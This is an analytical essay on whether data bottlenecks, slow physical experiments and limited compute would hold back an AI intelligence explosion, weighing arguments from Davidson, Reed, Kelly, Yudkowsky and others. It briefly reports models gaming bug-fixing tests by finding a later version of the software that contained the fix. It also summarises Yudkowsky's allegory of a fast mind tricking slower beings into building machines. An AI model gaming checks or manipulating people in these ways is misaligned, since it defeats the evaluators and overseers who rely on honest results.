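Running out of text is only one kind of data shortage. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short of quantity needs more of the same kind of data it already has, such as more articles like those in Wikipedia. A developer short of quality has poor examples of the right skill, such as solutions to hard mathematics problems that skip steps, and needs an expert to write better ones. A developer short of coverage has no examples of the skill at all. For example, a model may have seen thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but never an analyst building one.

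The internet's main weakness as training data is its coverage. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, writes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that it describes most jobs and offers plenty of commentary and advice, but has no record of anyone doing the work. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary and no games. A language model can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion and still play it poorly. Code is the main exception because the text of a program is the work itself, which helps to explain why models became good at programming so early. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to put in tens of billions of hours to make up for it. He thinks most other occupations are now where programming would have been without the internet.

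Some of the missing material is private data, such as messages and company files, which Villalobos and colleagues left out of their estimate because of legal obstacles and because it is scattered among competing companies. Some is tacit knowledge, which skilled people use without writing it down. Some doesn't exist yet. For example, Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most, and finding out would require building and flying them. Published science also has gaps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports a concern that it over-represents positive results, so a model trained on it learns too little about ideas that failed.

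### How much data a learner needs

How much these gaps matter depends on sample efficiency. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the average person of college age has encountered about 350 million words, or roughly 470 million tokens. A training set of 20 trillion tokens is about 43,000 times as large. Davidson thinks the ratio is higher, between 100,000 and a million.

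Driving is a similar case. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, or under 100 according to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions of hours. Those figures leave out the 16 or more years the teenager has already spent watching things move and learning to avoid them. Still, the human brain shows that a physical system can learn from far fewer examples than current models need. If AI researchers, human or artificial, matched this efficiency, most of the shortages above would become much less serious.

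### Data that machines can make

Developers already fill some of the gaps with synthetic data, which works best where a computer can check the answer. A model writes many solutions to a math problem, a program throws out the wrong ones, and the next model trains on the rest. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so the solutions that remain can be better than the model's average work.

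Training environments extend this to tasks with many steps. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI and described several of these environments. In one, a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of the Airbnb website. In another, it has to fix a bug in a software project.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes this kind of training as another way to make synthetic data. The developer uses compute to search for attempts that pass the check, then trains the model to produce more like them. But the search can find only what the model already does occasionally. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in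 10,000, the chance is 0.6 per cent, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Someone then has to show it how to do the task, and Patel concludes that developers need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field and skill.

Environments are also expensive to make well. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending a billion dollars in a year, which would buy half a million tasks at the higher price, not counting the cost of the simulated websites. Careless scoring can waste that money. Models have passed bug-fixing tasks by looking up a later version of the software that already contained the fix.

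Another approach is to rework what people have written. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested this on small models that had only a tenth of their ideal amount of text. New training text based on the original was worth up to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating the original. *It's All Training* (2026) trained a model of 600 million parameters on synthetic text alone. The same model trained on web pages could not give valid answers without extra training, and even then it trailed the synthetic-text version by double digits. Both results come from models far smaller than commercial ones. The synthetic text was also derived from human sources such as Wikipedia, so these methods extend the supply of human text but do not replace it.

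### Why a loop needs an outside signal

Models get worse when they learn mainly from their own unchecked output. Unusual cases turn up slightly less often in what a model writes than in what it read, so each successive model sees fewer of them. Researchers call this model collapse. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this decline is unavoidable if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero, as well as experiments in which careful selection of the data prevented it. They conclude that closed loops degrade but that developers don't need to run a completely closed one. Nobody has worked out how little outside information would be enough.

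One survey of AI self-improvement gives the rule "no external signal, no reliable improvement". It ranks formal proof checkers as the most reliable signal, followed by running the code, a second model acting as judge, and finally the model's own confidence. Across the papers it covers, self-improvement was strongest where the signal was most reliable, though the survey presents this as an observed pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment it describes, models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds. The amount that changed fell by 55 per cent, and the models were mostly rewording what they had. A single outside check in the third round led them to make substantive changes again.

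Self-assessment can also make a model worse. If training rewards confidence, it most strongly reinforces the mistakes the model is surest about. Training can fail even with a good check. One study of training on code used tests to determine whether each program worked. Success rates rose and then collapsed, in some cases almost to zero, because of how the training updates built on one another.

The outside signal can come from a proof checker or a running program instead of a person, and an AI can use either as often as its compute allows. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that progress in mathematics or programming would stop when human text ran out. It gives more reason to doubt progress on work that nobody knows how to score, including parts of AI research. Twelve leading models that judged 1,099 research proposals were consistently too optimistic about which were sound.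 Chen and colleagues could survey only published work, most of it a few months old, and AI companies may know more than they publish.

### Davidson's three phases

Davidson expects AI progress to go through three phases. Developers first scale up their models until AI matches people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion then takes place inside a data centre, and afterwards AI learns the thousands of other jobs in the economy. He thinks a lack of suitable data could significantly delay the first phase. There is plenty of code to learn from but little that demonstrates good research judgment, and training in one environment often helps little in others, so developers might have to build environments for most of what an AI researcher does.

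He is more confident about the second phase. A software intelligence explosion means getting the same ability from less compute and data, so it doesn't need a growing supply of text. Researchers can also reuse the same data in each experiment, and an AI company can learn from its own research without asking anyone's permission.

Quality is a harder problem. So far developers have improved their data by filtering out poor text and hiring people who know more than the model. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. Once AI is better than the best experts, developers won't be able to hire anyone who knows more than it does. The AI would have to make better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Davidson thinks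 this would work, because people can already set and check problems they can't solve, but that it would be slower and use scarce compute.

This slowdown could be larger than it sounds, because better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and his collaborators combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training sets from the same years. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score about 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from data quality, and Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has mattered far more than most other improvements. Most of the training sets in Patel's experiment were selected from one archive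 of web pages, and the gains from selection are limited. Davidson accepts that forecasts of an explosion, including his own, have been too aggressive if data will be much harder to improve.

But Patel's models were tiny, and large ones may gain less from careful filtering because they have room to store poor material along with the good. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, pointed out that improving a training set mostly means trying different selections and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do very well.

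Davidson also worries about ideas that nobody has written about. Current models understand the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, its successors would have only a few machine-written papers to learn from, and they might be worse at using the new design than people were at using the old one. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". A result from Chen and colleagues supports him. Instructions that people wrote for AI agents to consult raised the agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, but instructions written by language models made no measurable difference. An AI could address this problem by generating a broad collection of worked examples, or by finding a way to learn from fewer.

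He argues that neither problem would stop progress from speeding up, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. In an example from the notes to the Forethought essay, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50 per cent longer, the first takes six months and the second six weeks, which is still four times as fast.

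The arithmetic is right if the handicap stays the same, but the handicap might grow as AI moves further from anything people have written about. In Davidson's example, it would have to quadruple between the two steps to cancel the acceleration, which seems unlikely. But if each step took 90 per cent as long as the one before, the handicap would only have to grow by 11 per cent per step. The argument is therefore convincing if the explosion would have been fast anyway, but much weaker if it would barely have accelerated.

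Davidson says he would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is his judgment rather than a model's output. One reader of the essay suggested that there might be no explosion until AI could learn from as few examples as people do, since a researcher's judgment has to keep up with a constantly changing field. Davidson replies that AI could do without that ability for a while. People would keep handling the parts of the work with little data, or AI would get through them by constant checking and long thought, and its speed and numbers would make up for the inefficiency.

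### Whether a way of learning carries over

After such an explosion, the AI would be an excellent AI researcher with little experience of anything else. To argue what would come next, Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered both. Researchers designed the transformer for language, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved to help people hunt and gather, but it can also learn string theory. Davidson infers that if AI found a very sample-efficient learning method while working on digital tasks, the method would probably work on real-world ones too.

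The distinction is sound, and the photograph networks that found patterns in tables of airline delays also support it. But his examples show less than his argument needs. AlphaZero moved between board games that a computer could simulate perfectly. The transformer carried over to images and sound, but developers still had to supply large collections of both, so it lacked human sample efficiency. Of the three, only the brain learns from little data, and it evolved by dealing with the physical world. It carried over from messy problems to tidy ones, while a method developed in a data centre would have to carry over from tidy problems to messy ones.

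Davidson replies that AI companies could aim for transfer and measure it, which evolution never did. They could develop a method on programming and mathematics, try it on accounting software, government computer systems and a few real jobs, and keep improving it until it did well on all of them. Reed had argued four months earlier that this kind of testing would be misleading. His title comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. On one popular programming test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. If an AI picked a learning method based on test scores, the method might be good mainly at satisfying graders.

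Reed also thinks that there is some information no simulator can produce, however clever it is. Nobody can know what customers will pay for a new product before they have had the chance to buy it, and sample efficiency doesn't help a learner that has no samples. He is right that an AI would have to go out into the world to learn such things, but it might not need to stay there for long. A new shop manager doesn't know what will sell either, and she can learn a lot from the first few weeks of sales. In trades where results come quickly, a few real tasks, as in Davidson's plan, might soon reveal a bad learning method, but they would reveal much less about work whose results take years.

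### Experts, demonstrations and cars

The sceptics' other evidence comes from how developers train models now. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks the companies' spending suggests that they do not expect AI to learn on the job soon. If they did, they would have little reason to pay for training in each separate skill. He gives the example of a laboratory worker who learns to recognise macrophages, a type of immune cell, in slides that her laboratory prepares in its own way. Nobody would build a separate training programme for each such task, and workers are valuable because they can learn these tasks from a few words of feedback. Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, doubts that paying experts to cover every skill would ever lead to superintelligence, and he expects this approach to be slow and extremely expensive.

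The experts may also be hard to find. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies, including some that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. He told the news site Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world", meaning people skilled at attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and that building environments too quickly produces "slop". One of the founders Barber and Denain interviewed disagreed, saying that experts are not that hard to find but that it is hard to manage them and check their work. Either way, making good environments currently takes a lot of skilled human attention.

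Reed makes the same point about knowledge that experts have never put into words. He thinks the AI would first need months of recordings, even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described what they were doing and answered the AI's questions. He expects the first attempt to fail, after which people would need more time to work out how to use this unfamiliar kind of data. He expects enough such delays to make an intelligence explosion take several years longer.

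Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example. Like AlphaZero, the cars improved with practice, but this took decades rather than hours. A car on a real road can't practise millions of times a day, and safety limits what it may try. The cars learned inefficiently from each example, so a better learner might have needed much less practice. Developers would still have had to show that it was safe in rare situations, which come up only after a great deal of driving.

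McIntyre, Patel and Millidge mostly describe the methods of 2025 and 2026, and Davidson agrees that those methods could not automate the economy. Their evidence counts most against a quick end to his first phase, where he also thinks data could cause a significant delay. Patel himself expects AI to become far more powerful once it can learn on the job. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site, he suggests the result might be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI improves by doing many different jobs across the economy. This would also be fast, but it would depend on employers from the beginning.

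### A thousand recorded workers

Davidson estimates that collecting data on a job would take four months if everyone co-operated. A thousand people would record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, which he says would give an AI 300 years of experience (more exactly, 4,000 months, or about 333 years). At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 600,000 hours, which is far more than anyone needs to learn a trade but less than the millions of hours that Waymo's cars have driven. The plan would work for an AI that learned as efficiently as a person, but could easily fail for one that learned as slowly as current systems.

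The recordings would also cover many people but last only four months, so they could not show anything that takes longer, such as how a bridge design turned out or whether a new employee was a good choice. Recordings of a thousand accountants from May to August would not show a year-end. Cameras would also miss most of what people were thinking, and McIntyre considers such recordings too unstructured for current training methods. For a job that only one person does, Davidson accepts that the AI would have to follow that person like an apprentice.

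Employers may refuse to take part. Many companies make money because they know something their competitors don't, and an AI trained on their records could pass the benefit to everyone. Davidson notes that the most successful sales pitch to businesses is currently a promise never to train on their data. Some companies try to keep AI out altogether. Barber and Denain mention that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its website and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* argues that private data is a large untapped source and cites businesses that now connect ChatGPT to their messages and documents. But a model that looks something up in a company's files is not training on them, and it keeps nothing that it could use for other customers.

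Davidson replies that an AI company could afford to pay more for the data than the business would ever earn from keeping it secret. But he gives an example of how this might fail, with three companies that make bread, butter and cheese. Each earns one dollar a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn nine dollars. If only two sold, it would earn five, and the third could demand four of them because nobody could make a sandwich without it. The two that sold would be left with one dollar between them, half what they earned before. An equal split of the nine dollars would give each company three, so each would do better by being the only one to refuse.

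He is more optimistic about private arrangements, in which an AI learns from one company's records and works only for that company. The company would keep its secrets, though the AI would learn more slowly than if it could combine the records of many companies. Once one company in a competitive industry had such an AI, the others would find it hard to do without one, so he guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Hospitals, public agencies and monopolies face less competition and could hold out longer.

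Refusals of this kind would slow AI's spread through the economy much more than its progress in AI research, since AI companies own the records of their own research. The main exception is hardware, where firms such as TSMC hold the knowledge. Reed thinks owners of data have more bargaining power than they realise, and that AI companies may decide to enter other industries themselves, one at a time. They could then collect the data without anyone's permission, but only as fast as the new businesses did their work.

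## Experiments that take time in the physical world

Some facts aren't recorded anywhere because nobody has done the experiment that would reveal them. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, an AI that can analyse the results in a second will still have to wait five years for them. The more an AI's growth depends on such experiments, the more the time they take will limit it.

### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

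Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made this argument in late 2008 against a story then popular among people who expected a Singularity, a period of runaway technological progress. In the story, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power in a few hours, works out how proteins fold in a few more, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better machines.

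Kelly's *Thinkism* is named after the mistake he saw in this story, the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading everything published about cells, because those publications don't yet contain the answer. Finding it takes experiments, and experiments on living things take "calendar time" because a cell's metabolism has its own pace. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, but someone has to test them against the things they simulate.

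This is a good argument against instant discoveries, but it is much weaker support for Kelly's opening claim that his readers need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes. Even an AI that fitted 50 years of medical research into five would have waited for many experiments. Kelly hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly, but he gave no figure.

Protein folding has since provided evidence for both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and far faster. But it had learned from some 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about 50 years.

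*Think Twice* (2013), a published reply, separates two questions that Kelly treats as one: how much a mind can conclude from the data it already has, and whether experiments have to go at the speed people are used to. Its best evidence on the first question is historical, and suggests that useful discoveries can go unmade for centuries even when the means exist. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in one until 1783. People had lenses for over two thousand years before they built microscopes good enough to reveal cells.

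Another of its examples is weaker. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they had seen pictures of him before, so they already had most of the information they needed to recognise him.

### How much a mind could infer from a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a bolder claim about inference in a May 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which they work out is a picture of a universe with different physics. A new picture arrives every ten years, and by the fifth they can predict what it will look like. They eventually get access to the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and trick an alien into mixing chemicals that turn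 into tiny machines. All this takes half a billion years on Earth but three days for the aliens. The people in the story stand for a fast AI, while the slow, trusting aliens stand for us.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts a limit, since each new bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But ten well-chosen bits could in principle pick out one of 1,024 equally likely theories, and people use information far less efficiently than that.

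The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied that the apple contains almost no evidence about gravity. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, each will move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls it. Henry Cavendish could measure the attraction in the 1790s only because he built a balance with very heavy lead balls and shielded it from draughts. Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder, because the two differ by roughly one part in a billion near the Earth's surface. More video wouldn't help much, because after 2,000 frames the next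 one adds almost no information. titotal also reveals that the pictures of an apple and some grass in the post were computer graphics, made by software that did not simulate either Newton's or Einstein's version of gravity.

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would think general relativity fairly likely to be true. Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration", which is plausible but much less useful. An AI with a long list of possible laws of gravity would still need the right equipment to find out which one was true. Yudkowsky's own rules imply as much, since he notes that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. Even the people in his story rely on the aliens' experiments and laboratories. The story does make a good case that the amount of data science needs depends partly on who is analysing it, but since it is fiction,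 it can't show how much less a better mind would need.

### The arithmetic of a fixed delay

Suppose a project takes five years, of which researchers spend four thinking and one waiting for mice to age. Amdahl's law applies here too, with waiting in place of the work that cannot run in parallel. Researchers who thought ten times as fast would do the four years of thinking in about five months and finish the project in about 17 months, 3.6 times as fast as before. At a hundred times the speed they would need about twelve and a half months, and at unlimited speed they would still need twelve, so faster thinking can speed up the project by at most a factor of five. If waiting took up half the original time, the limit would be a factor of two, and if it took up 2 per cent, a factor of 50.

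The time an experiment takes limits how quickly one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. With enough laboratories, a million copies of an AI could start a million year-long projects together and finish them all a year later. The delay matters most when each step needs the result of the one before, as in recursive self-improvement. If every new generation of AI had to wait a year for a physical experiment, there could be at most one generation a year. That would rule out growth to infinity in a finite time, because such growth needs ever shorter cycles, but each generation might still be far better than the last.

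The calculation also assumes that nobody can shorten the wait, and this is the assumption that *Think Twice* disputes.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Thinking can sometimes save a lot of calendar time. Suppose one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, and a test takes a week but can be done on a mixture of samples. Testing the samples one at a time could take almost 20 years. Testing half of them together, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, would find the contaminated one in ten weeks. A faster method is to number the samples in binary and make ten mixtures, one for each digit, each containing all the samples with a 1 in that place. The ten results give the digits of the contaminated sample's number, so running all the tests at once finds it in a week, which is the minimum because a single test takes that long.

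*Think Twice* proposes running experiments faster, on a smaller scale, in parallel and with a better choice of what to test. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once using 23 nanolitres of each, and hypothetical warehouses full of such machines. Its claim that a superintelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser mind learns from a thousand is a guess, but there is now some evidence that AI can choose trials well. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, from August 2026, reports a test in which Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets. They succeeded with 14, and between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked. If a quarter of designs bind, testing ten gives a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. If only one in a thousand did, a laboratory would have to test almost 2,900 for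 the same chance. However, finding a protein that binds is only an early step towards a drug, and the slow steps come later.

Simulation can eliminate poor candidates before anyone makes them. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, simulations cut these to forty, the laboratory chooses six to make, and only two fit into the instrument's schedule. DeBardeleben points out that the simulations depend on earlier measurements, so good data from past experiments become more valuable as simulations become easier to run.

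Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the thing they care about. In trials of HIV drugs, for example, they can measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see who falls ill. But the faster measurement can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths, until a trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo. Researchers usually have to check a fast measurement against the slow one before they can trust it, but after that they can use it in every later trial.

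Some of the delay in experiments comes from human work rather than physical processes. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of finding patients for clinical trials, which takes staff a lot of time because they have to read through medical records. AI could do much of that reading.

### Prediction in chaotic systems

A simulation can replace an experiment only while its predictions stay close to what would really happen. In a chaotic system, they soon diverge because any error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 6.6 days, because errors grow tenfold in about 3.3 doublings. Measuring them a thousand times as precisely would add about 20 days. A cleverer forecaster could use a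 better model, but the measurement errors would still double every two days.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts calculated how quickly a pinball game becomes unpredictable. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a bumper. Since nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, even a superintelligence could not predict the game beyond 12 bounces.

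Chaos limits prediction much more than it limits achievement. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and aim again instead of trying to predict a dozen bounces. Engineers likewise correct small errors before they grow. Averages are also often predictable even when details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Chemists, too, usually need the average behaviour of a very large number of molecules, not the path of each one. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to an AI that plans everything in advance from a simulation, but a weak one to an AI that keeps measuring and adjusting.

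### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests comparing fields by how much more intelligence would help each one, much as economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker or machine. It would help a lot in some fields, but others are limited by something else. Particle physicists, he writes, already have plenty of clever theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Other fields may be limited by time, because cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, or by human laws, habits, chaos or the laws of physics.

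Amodei expects high returns from AI in biology, even though experiments there are slow. He argues that much of the field's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, often made by the same few people, and that many of these could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. Amodei also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. As a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients, although it must still follow each patient for just as long. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

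If biology were a single project, a tenfold speed-up would be possible only if unavoidable waiting made up no more than 10 per cent of the time it takes now. Amodei doesn't calculate this share, and as the head of an AI company he has an interest in optimism. But he gives a reason to think the share is lower than it looks today. He expects the outside world to hold AI back a great deal at first, and less as AI finds better experiments and ways around the obstacles. Kelly's examples come from the early part of that process.

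### What scientists and laboratories reported in 2026

Recent evidence suggests that AI is already moving the bottleneck in research towards experiments. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. The journalist Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent and shrunk for about a quarter. Of those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

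Kelly would have predicted roughly this, since more ideas wait to be tested when ideas become easier to produce. But the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and they were estimating their own time. Progress could also speed up while more ideas wait, because a laboratory with more ideas to choose from can test better ones. The survey also doesn't show how much anyone could speed up the testing.

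Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much AI might speed up different fields. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's present abilities, and rise 15- or 16-fold if AI did all the non-physical work. These scenarios depend on the model's assumptions, and Anthropic does not present them as forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry. The sessions are consistent with this, since scientists hardly used Claude for the tasks AI was least suited to, which include most physical tasks.

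Automated laboratories could reduce some of these delays by letting an AI choose an experiment, run it with robots and use the result to choose the next. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used such a laboratory to look for cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells. It tried over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40 per cent. Because each round included thousands of tests, it had to wait for results only six times.

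That problem suited robots well because the experiments were small, quick and nearly identical. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. DeBardeleben agrees that they work best where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardized, and expects them to help less in fields that depend on fieldwork, rare observations or very large machines. For example, a robot's ability to work all night does little to help an astronomer who is waiting for a supernova.

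DeBardeleben accepts much of the objection that an AI clever enough to flood laboratories with ideas should also be clever enough to choose among them and check the results. He thinks the remaining limit is whatever reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement that nobody has made or a decision that some institution must answer for.

### Why mathematics and software mostly escape

Mathematical proofs are an exception, because a computer can find and check them without waiting for the physical world. DeBardeleben illustrates this with a public table of 126 network problems. Each entry records the largest known network in which no point has more than a certain number of links and no two points are more than a certain number of steps apart. Between January and 7 October 2026, people replaced records 192 times, changing 80 of the 126 entries. This burst came just as AI tools for such problems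 were spreading, though the table's history is incomplete and the timing does not prove that AI was responsible.

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The slow part is now the mathematicians' work of reviewing the results, correcting them where necessary and absorbing them into the field. An AI could build on a computer-checked proof without waiting for that work.

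Software development depends nearly as little on physical experiments. A program can run another program's tests in seconds, though it may take months to learn whether customers like the result. Most AI research is also software, so a self-improving AI could do much of the work on itself without growing cells or building a collider. Kelly's argument is therefore much stronger against rapid progress in medicine or materials than against rapid progress in AI. The physical world would still affect AI research through hardware, because new chips need new materials and factories. AI researchers also have to wait for their own experiments, and a large training run can take months. But they can often shorten the wait with more chips or a more efficient method, and they can learn a lot from smaller runs.

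## Whether AI research needs more computing power or only more thinking

More chips would shorten AI researchers' wait for experiments, but in a software intelligence explosion the supply of compute is fixed, so more and better thinking would have to make up for the lack of new chips.

### Why AI researchers run experiments

Nobody can reliably tell from theory whether a change to a model's design will help, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare the results. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying that researchers test lots of ideas in small models, try the ones that work in medium-sized models, and run still larger experiments before adding the best to the recipe for the next big model.

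Researchers need the larger tests because small ones can mislead them. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI and said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. An idea can also look bad at small scale and work at large scale. Ho thinks that training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of effort, though the same technique became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

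These tests are expensive. Ho and Whitfill (2025) report in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024 and $700 million on salaries. If AIs replaced the staff, the company would still have to pay for experiments, and the AIs would need some of the same chips for thinking. For now, the thinking is the cheaper part. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) report in *ComputeWise* that the text an AI agent generates while doing research costs almost nothing compared with the chips that run its experiments.

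### A formula for thinking and compute

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine, called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

*Y* = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the speed at which AI software improves, *K* is the compute available for research, and *L* is the amount of thinking done by researchers, human or AI. All three equal 1 today, so a *Y* of 10 means progress ten times as fast as now. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to thinking at the starting point, and Davidson sets it at one half. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below one and therefore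 a bottleneck.

The top speed is the limit of *Y* as *L* grows while *K* stays at 1. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches α^(1/ρ), which is 2^(−1/ρ) with equal weights. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times today's speed, and if ρ is −0.4, it is 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times. AI researchers could not make progress any faster than this on the same chips, however many or clever they were.

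Extra thinking speeds up progress less and less, long before progress reaches the ceiling. If ρ is −0.2 and the amount of thinking grows a thousandfold, *L*^ρ is about 0.25, the sum in the brackets is about 0.63, and progress is only about ten times as fast as today. The table gives the speed of progress for other cases, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Increase in thinking | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
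|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000-fold | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

When ρ is exactly zero, the formula simplifies to Cobb–Douglas, *Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α), which has no ceiling. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times as fast, which is more optimistic than any entry in the thousandfold row.

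The weight α makes a big difference to the ceiling, although Davidson treats it as less important than ρ. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending that compute accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of the cost of research, with two-thirds as their central figure. If companies divide their money efficiently, α should equal that share. With α at two-thirds, the ceiling for a ρ of −0.2 drops from 32 to about 7.6. Progress also speeds up much less in the Cobb–Douglas version, where a thousandfold increase in thinking then makes it only ten times faster.

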